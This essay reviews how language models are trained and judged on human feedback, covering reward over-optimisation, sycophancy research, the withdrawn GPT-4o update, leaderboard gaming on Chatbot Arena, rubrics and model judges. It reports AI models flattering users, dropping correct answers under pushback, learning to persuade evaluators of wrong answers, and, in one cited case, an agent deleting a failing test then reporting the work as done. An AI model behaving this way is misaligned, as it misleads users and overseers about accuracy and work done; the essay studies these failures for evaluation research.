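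This more cautious approach still produced gains. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. But engagement isn't the same as usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a company might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want.

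OpenAI also used reactions directly in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It considered the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but it withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that interactions with ChatGPT and Codex may be used for training, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs, but doesn't specify whether clicks still serve as rewards.

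Live feedback has also spread to programming, even though automated tests are available there. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, converts users' interactions with its Composer model into training signals and can produce an updated version every five hours. Its reason is that the computer running the code is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work.

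## What happens when approval becomes the target

Developers who train a model on people's reactions usually check the result by collecting more reactions. The case for human feedback relies on people's judgements both to measure quality (the fourth premise) and to train the model (the fifth), but training on those judgements may make them a worse measure. This is the danger in Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." For example, exam results are good evidence of what pupils know until teachers start drilling pupils on the likely questions.

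### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, the program that predicts annotators' choices. To test how far they could push this training, they varied the penalty that kept each summariser close to its starting point. People then compared the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the two were anticorrelated, so people tended to like summaries less when the reward model scored them higher.

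A small fault in a reward model can make outputs worse once a language model is trained to maximise the reward. One of Stiennon and colleagues' later reward models was biased towards longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training can then raise the reward by adding words. Optimising for ROUGE had the same problem, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

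Mapping the whole curve would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the choices of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as correct by definition and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

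They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a request and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score *R* closely followed these formulas:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *d* is the distance the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The constants *a* and *b* depend on factors such as the size of the smaller reward model. Optimisation brings a gain, set by *a*, and a loss, set by *b*, that grows faster than the gain.

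For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses invented constants, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

In best-of-*n* selection, true quality peaks at about *n* = 150 answers. Anyone watching only the smaller reward model's score would see it improve up to *n* = 60,000, because adding answers can raise the highest score but never lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

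Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

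Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

The fourth and fifth premises can still both be true. Training on a reward model improves real quality up to a point, and a developer can look for that point by asking people to judge the model's outputs again.

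### Errors in the reward model and errors in people

Collecting new feedback helps only if annotators can see what has gone wrong. If a reward model happened to favour the word "certainly", training would fill the answers with it, and the next group of annotators would complain. But if annotators themselves miss mistakes in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, a reward model that copied them perfectly would reward those mistakes, and the next group would approve of them too.

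| Measure | If training exploits errors in the reward model | If training exploits errors in people's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Rises | Rises |
| New votes from similar people | Fall | Rise |
| Check against the facts | Usually falls | Stays flat or falls |

Stiennon and colleagues' curve belongs in the middle column, since people could tell that the over-optimised summaries were bad. Everything in Gao and colleagues' experiment belongs there too, because their gold standard couldn't be wrong. The cases in the right-hand column are the greater threat to human feedback as a measure, because more feedback of the same kind makes the model look better.

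### Sycophancy

The best-studied example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. They often repeated a user's misattribution of a famous poem, even though they could name the real poet when asked directly. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

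To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

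In a harder test, the researchers took 266 common misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer that agreed with each one to answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the false answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

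This test was deliberately severe. Each false answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. But a strong optimiser searches for this kind of answer, so it fairly tests what heavy training might produce.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two kinds of sycophancy less common. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often, though some sycophancy was present before that stage.

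Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation that fits these mixed results. Training on a reward makes high-scoring answers more likely, so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers are over-represented among them. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(*kg*)

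where *g* is the extra reward for agreeing and *k* is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and agreement earns an extra 0.5. If *k* is 2, the odds rise to 0.68 and the model agrees 40% of the time. If *k* is 4, it agrees 65% of the time. But if correcting the user earned the extra 0.5 instead, the stronger training would cut agreement to about 3%.

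Shapira and colleagues then measured this gap in publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*n* sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Training with these reward models therefore makes a model more likely to correct most mistakes, but more likely to agree with a large minority of them.

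Some sycophancy arises before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, already showed some deference to users' claims. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training.

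Sycophancy can also spread without anybody rewarding flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it in OLMo 3, an open model, to training on preference pairs. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, while six methods that learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers each produced at least as large an increase as the original training. OLMo 3 had picked up a difference in behaviour between the models that wrote the two sets of answers, so a developer can't rely on reading the preferred answers to find the problem. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

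These studies define sycophancy by rules, such as whether the model changes a correct answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers haven't tested what people perceive as sycophantic. This gap matters more for praise than for false statements, because readers differ on when kindness becomes flattery.

### Answers that convince without being correct

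An alert judge can learn to spot sycophancy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a more worrying possibility, that RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise even when people are looking for mistakes.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct decisions. They judged 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

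For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train one for programming, but they had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
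|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the three models more often, although correctness barely changed in any of them. The reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

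Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, give good reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF produced this result, which had looked like strong evidence that it teaches models to mislead people. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the passages at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer, so there was little to learn except persuasion. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

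Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with Arena-based rewards, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little beyond guessing.

Wen and colleagues replied to Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. They have a point, since three minutes isn't long enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). But Wen and colleagues' paper didn't mention the missing text, and a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their work weakens the programming result but doesn't overturn it.

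Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that training on approval can teach persuasion when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, but can teach accuracy when both do, even with a reward learned from Arena votes. The risk of teaching persuasion is therefore greatest on work that judges can't check, such as a long legal analysis that a client reads in ten minutes.

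### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the same problem in a product. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

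OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account on 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the reward based on users' clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and because OpenAI released the changes together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the click-based reward contributed.

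Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares versions by clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because it gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

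The A/B test couldn't independently check the new reward, because both relied partly on the same clicks. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter them and then do well in the test. People noticed the problem within days of the full release, so human judgement wasn't useless, but a click after one pleasant answer measures something different from an opinion formed over a weekend of use.

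OpenAI then said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Picking the best of many versions

Approval can become a target even if the model isn't trained on it. If a developer tests ten versions of a model with voters and releases the winner, the votes have shaped the product.

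Suppose the ten versions are equally good, each with a true rating of 1,400, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Chance will put some measurements above 1,400 and some below. The highest of the ten will be too high by about 1.54 standard errors on average, so the winner will appear to be rated about 1,415. The expected excess is about 6 points with two versions and about 20 with 27.

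This excess comes from luck, so new votes reduce or remove it. If the developer discards the test votes and starts again, the winner's expected rating returns to 1,400. If the old votes stay in the total but nine times as many new ones arrive, only about 1.5 points of the excess remain. The harm is greatest just after a release, when journalists and customers are paying the most attention.

In practice the versions also differ, and voters may really prefer the winner. The part of the gain that comes from this preference would remain if new votes were collected. That is good for buyers if their preferences match the voters', but bad if the version won only because its answers were the longest or most agreeable.

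### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies could privately test several unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

To measure the effect of the practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is well within the margins of error of about 20 points each way, so it illustrates how chance can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulations are less useful for judging the size of the effect, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing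 ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another.

Companies with more models on the site also collected more of its data. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. This data could help with training because prompts recur. In the researchers' own sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

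They tested the value of the data by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B, with a language model as the judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats the large gain on Arena-style prompts and the flat MMLU score as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The results are consistent with overfitting, but a multiple-choice test like MMLU wouldn't show whether the model had also improved at chat elsewhere. Real requests from another service would have been a better comparison.

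Llama 4 became the best-known case. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Arena changed its policy and said Meta should have made this clearer. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked far lower. The experimental model may well have deserved its votes, but users could learn little from them about the downloadable version.

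Arena disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*, arguing that a developer who chooses to submit fewer models isn't being treated unfairly, and that testing before release helps developers find the version Arena's users like best. The second point is reasonable, since a developer has to choose between versions somehow, but it doesn't justify hiding the other scores. The paper recommends publishing every result permanently and limiting each company to, say, three private versions at a time, which would keep most of the benefit of testing.

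### Conflicts of interest

Arena sells performance analysis to some of the companies it ranks, so it has a commercial reason to keep large developers happy. The analysis may also help paying developers appeal to Arena's voters, even if Arena treats every vote fairly. This isn't evidence that Arena has ever changed a rating for a customer.

Arena's critics also have interests at stake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors who worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after deciding that the site was showing one of their models too rarely, and they disclosed this. The best protection against bias on either side is data that outsiders can check, including how many versions each company tested, how often each model appeared and who paid for what.

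### Defences

A developer can protect a measure by keeping it apart from training and selection. How well this works depends on what has gone wrong.

| Check | Errors in the reward model | Errors in people's judgement | A lucky winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New votes from the same judges | Detects them | Misses them | Detects it |
| New judges who supplied no training data | Detects them | Detects only the old judges' peculiarities | Detects it |
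| Judges with more time and access to sources | Detects them | Detects many of them | Detects it |
| Factual or practical test never used in training or selection | Detects those it covers | Detects those it covers | Detects it for the quality it tests |

OpenAI also had new judges rate InstructGPT, and their ratings were good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the original contractors' tastes. But the new judges couldn't have exposed a false statement that both groups would believe.

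It may also help to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophancy, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that matches it. A developer could still ask users whether an answer is what they wanted and have somebody else check the facts.

Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting the right penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief stops sycophancy from growing while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example where agreement earned an extra 0.5, the penalty would be 0.5, and the model would go on agreeing 20% of the time. The method needs a program that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement. Training could teach the model to exploit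 the program's errors, so developers would still need a separate test at the end.

Any such test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer uses a sycophancy test to pick the best of ten versions of a model, the winner's score will be too high, for the same reason that the best of ten Arena ratings is too high. To avoid this, a law firm that trains a model on its lawyers' preferences could set aside fifty old contracts with known mistakes and use them only once, to test the version it intends to adopt.

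## Expert graders, written criteria and model judges

The fifty old contracts make a good test because somebody already knows where the mistakes are. In new work, a grader has to find them, which can take much longer than casting a vote. Anyone can read a wedding speech in a few minutes, but a financial analysis may run to several spreadsheets, which a reader without training in finance couldn't check even in a week.

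People now give models a lot of this kind of work. In one week of 2026, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in Agent Mode, where a model can run commands, search the web and write files. Users mostly began by assigning a whole job instead of asking for advice. One of the largest jobs was an autopilot for an underwater vehicle.

An agent usually finishes by summarizing what it has done, and a hurried user may judge the work by that summary. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted one failing test, then reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. A user who read only the report would probably have approved the work.

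Evaluators can recruit graders who do the relevant work professionally, write down in advance what a good answer must contain, or have another language model grade the answers. They often combine these methods.

### Professionals as graders

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is the best-known test that relies on professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished piece for each, such as a legal brief or a care plan. A typical task took them about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse.

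On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors who judged InstructGPT. Professionals may well catch errors that contractors would miss, but they also differ over what makes a good brief.

Scores have risen quickly. In the original study, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures count ties as successes, and they compare the model with one professional's attempt, not the best work the profession can produce. They also don't measure how serious the failures were. A firm could tolerate a model that lost 17% of comparisons because of dull slides, but not because of invented court cases.

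GDPval also gave the models complete instructions and one attempt. Real work often involves finding out what the client wants, which may be partly why Hong, at Epoch AI, found no model that met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Grading on this scale is expensive because one comparison took a professional more than an hour on average. At an hour each, three opinions on each of the 220 public tasks would take 660 hours for every new model. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. However, OpenAI didn't consider the grader good enough to replace them.

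### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking an answer. Experts can write a rubric once and reuse it for every later model. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. Each conversation has its own rubric, with about ten criteria on average and 48,562 in total. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do.

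score = points for all the criteria that apply ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a user writes, "My father took a double dose of his blood pressure tablets and feels faint. What should I do?" The table shows how three possible answers score on a short rubric invented for this example.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services or a poison helpline now | +8 | Yes | No | No |
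| Asks which tablets he took and how many | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises that he lie down and not drive | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **13/20 = 65%** | **12/20 = 60%** | **4/20 = 20%** |

The rubric's main advantage over a vote is that it can penalise an omission. The user may find B clear and reassuring without knowing that it lacks the most important piece of advice. A physician who writes the criteria includes that advice, so anyone who marks B has to look for it. A rubric also gives an absolute score, so two bad answers can both fail.

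But B's score is only five points below A's, and many doctors would consider B a failure however well it did on everything else. Adding up points assumes that each criterion is worth the same whatever the rest of the answer contains. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) cite interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. They also prove that, for some reasonable patterns of preference, even the best weighted sum can be about as inaccurate as random guessing.

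That proof concerns the worst case. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah compared a weighted sum with a more flexible method, which assumes only that a better mark on one criterion never lowers the overall score. The flexible method cut the avoidable error by up to 69%, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A weighted sum may therefore be good enough for many purposes if the designer handles essential criteria separately. For example, the rubric could cap an answer's score at 20% if it fails to tell the user to seek urgent help.

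Written weights can also make judgements fairer. Kitch and Shah analysed reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers mark each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, then give an overall rating. Reviewers combined these marks differently. In a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had combined the marks in the same way. A rubric with fixed weights removes this source of luck, though someone still has to choose the weights.

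Rubrics also miss whatever their writers didn't anticipate. If answer A also recommended a dangerous home remedy, it would still score 65%, because no criterion covers remedies. Automated tests for code have the same weakness, which is one reason maintainers reject changes that pass them.

### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric produces a number, which developers can also use as a reward in training. This extends checked rewards to requests with no single right answer, such as the one about the tablets.

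In a common training method, the model writes several answers to a request, and the developer compares each answer's score with the group's average. A, B and C average 48%, so A is 17 points above the average, B is 12 above and C is 28 below. Training on these scores would make the model much less likely to suggest waiting until morning, but it would also make B more likely, even though B never tells the user to get help. A weakness that barely affects a ranking can therefore lead a model to learn a bad habit, and a limit on B's score would matter even more in training than in evaluation.

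Rubrics and votes can be used together. Arena (2026) trained image generators on a combination of rubric scores and five million votes from its users. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place in Arena's live ranking. A rubric could check that a picture contains the three cats the user asked for, and votes could show whether people find it attractive.

Models can also over-optimise rewards from rubrics. If a rubric gives points for mentioning possible causes of a headache, a model can earn them by listing every cause it knows, which is tiring to read and may frighten the user. Developers should have physicians read a sample of the high-scoring answers and say whether they would give those answers to a patient.

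### How a model judge works

Marking one model on HealthBench requires nearly 49,000 decisions about whether a criterion applies, so OpenAI used a language model, GPT-4.1, to make them. Its decisions matched those of physicians about as well as physicians' decisions matched one another.

A language model that grades answers in place of a person is called a model judge. To compare two answers, an evaluator usually follows these steps:

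1. Give the judge the user's request, both answers and instructions on what to look for.
2. Ask it to explain its reasoning and then choose A, B or a tie.
3. Swap the order of the answers and ask again.
4. Count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made the case for using language models as judges. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites their finding that GPT-4's choices matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. On the MT-bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. These percentages leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped. With those included, the figures were 66% and 63%. By either count, GPT-4 agreed with an expert at least as often as another expert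 did, but the higher figures alone overstate how reliable both are.

### Position, length and self-preference

The third step is there because many judges favour an answer for its position. In the 2023 study, on a set of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%.

Model judges can also favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, and the other two judges did so in 91%. Stronger judges may resist such crude padding, but longer answers with slightly more content are harder to deal with, for the same reason that they are hard to correct for in human votes.

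A third bias is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, from 2024, found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text written by other models or by people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, self-preference grew in proportion. Removing the models' names from the answers therefore doesn't solve the problem.

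Self-preference is sometimes justified, because a strong model often does write the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on questions with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference in strong models was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. This happens less often overall because strong models make fewer mistakes, but the cases are concentrated on questions that the judge finds hard.

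The bias persists. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. For example, if people picked a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would pick its own answers in 68%. Some of the difference could come from judges being right where voters were wrong, since Arena used human preference as the baseline. But it is still too large to ignore when a developer uses its own model as the judge to show that the model is better than a rival's.

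Two easy precautions are to use a judge from a different company and to use several judges. A panel can dilute one model's bias towards itself, but not a bias that all its models share. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had five models from different companies answer 25 prompts and rank all five answers, including their own. Claude came first with an average score of 3.49, and Grok second with 3.38. The margins of error were only about 0.05, but they came from running the same 25 prompts five times. The panel would probably give a similar result on those prompts again, but might not on different ones. Khan states that the scores measure neither correctness nor human preference.

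### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
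| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The low correlations are a bigger problem than the generous scores, because they mean that the model judges often rank answers differently from people. If the judges were equally generous to every answer, the ranking would stay the same and their generosity wouldn't matter much.

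These results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026, because both models were small and fairly old, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a far weaker model than anyone would now evaluate. The nine people also agreed with one another unusually closely for open-ended answers, with an average correlation of 0.967. But with any judge, getting the same result three times shows only that it is stable, and an evaluator still needs to compare its scores with something else.

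### The circularity of checking judges against people

Evaluators usually check model judges against human preferences, which makes the argument for using them circular. They turn to model judges partly because people miss errors, then choose the judge that agrees with people most often.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers. They pick the better answer in 80 pairs, and in the other 20 they choose a confidently stated wrong answer. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with them 80% of the time. A judge that copied all their choices would agree 100% of the time and look like the better judge. On harder work, where people might pick the better answer only half the time, a perfect judge would agree with them 50% of the time, the same rate as a judge that tossed a coin.

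High agreement with people is therefore good evidence that a model judge is accurate on tasks that people judge well. The evidence gets weaker as the work gets harder to check, which is where evaluators most need help. A judge trained on people's choices may also learn their bias toward assertive answers and apply it quickly to a very large number of comparisons.

Arena's AutoEval, introduced in July 2026, uses a reward model trained on Arena users' votes to cast provisional votes on each new model, which gives a ranking in "under an hour, not days". Because the reward model is designed to predict users' votes, it shouldn't be expected to catch faults that voters miss. It may also be less accurate for a model that writes in an unfamiliar way, as Meta's reward models were on later batches of comparisons. Arena labels AutoEval scores and updates them once enough people have voted, so this kind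 of error should be temporary.

This isn't entirely circular, because evaluators can check a judge against facts. They can give it questions with known answers, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did, or plant errors in good work and count how many it finds. The law firm could change a date or delete a liability clause in twenty old contracts and see whether the judge detects the changes. But a judge that finds a wrong date might still miss a weak legal argument, so success on checkable errors is only partial evidence that it can find other kinds.

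A model judge can also check things that people seldom have time to check. Arena's "Interaction-as-a-Judge", from November 2026, uses agents that operate a computer to evaluate applications by trying them out. The researchers used this interaction as the only reward in training, and the trained model gained 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of votes against a model with its old rating. This is encouraging because trying the applications gave the judge useful information. But the gain was measured in votes, so it doesn't show whether the applications also improved in ways that voters wouldn't notice.

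### Cost, coverage and who sets the standard

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Who sets the standard | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional graders | High for every new model | Occupations with willing experts, and a few hundred tasks at most for each round | Each grader, case by case | Faults that professionals miss, and whether the work succeeds when somebody uses it |
| Written criteria | High at first, then low if a model does the marking | Requests for which experts have written a rubric | The people who write the criteria and choose the points | Anything that isn't on the list, and marking errors |
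| Model judge | Low | Almost any request | The people who write its instructions, and those whose preferences it learned from | Errors it shares with the models it marks or the people who tested it |

Model judges are the cheapest graders and can cover the most outputs, but a careful evaluator would still use experts where their time makes the most difference. Professionals could write criteria for the most serious mistakes, a model judge could apply them to thousands of outputs, and the professionals could then regrade a random sample. The sample has to include outputs the judge approved, because experts who see only the outputs it rejected will find its false alarms but none of the mistakes it missed.

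### Arena's ranking from agent sessions

Arena changed its own method when its users began to give models longer jobs. In the agent ranking it launched in June 2026, users don't compare two answers. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and measures how the session goes, with this basic formula:

effect of a model = average result in its sessions − average result if every model were equally likely

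If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, the average is 60%, and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise give their hardest jobs to the strongest model, which would make it look worse. Arena began with five signals, and it calculates an effect for each one and then averages the effects.

| Signal | What Arena records | Who or what decides |
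|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The user |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | The user's words, which Arena classifies |
| Steerability | Whether the agent carries out corrections | The user's response to the attempted fix |
| Recovery from command errors | How long the agent takes to run a working command after a failed one | Fixed rules at first, a model judge since October |
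| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | The record of the session |

People therefore still judge much of the result, but they do it while doing their own work instead of by voting. They have seen more than an Arena voter, because they have tried to use what the agent made. But they see only one model's work, so their clicks depend on their standards, which rise over time. Random assignment helps, because models tested in the same week face equally strict users. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

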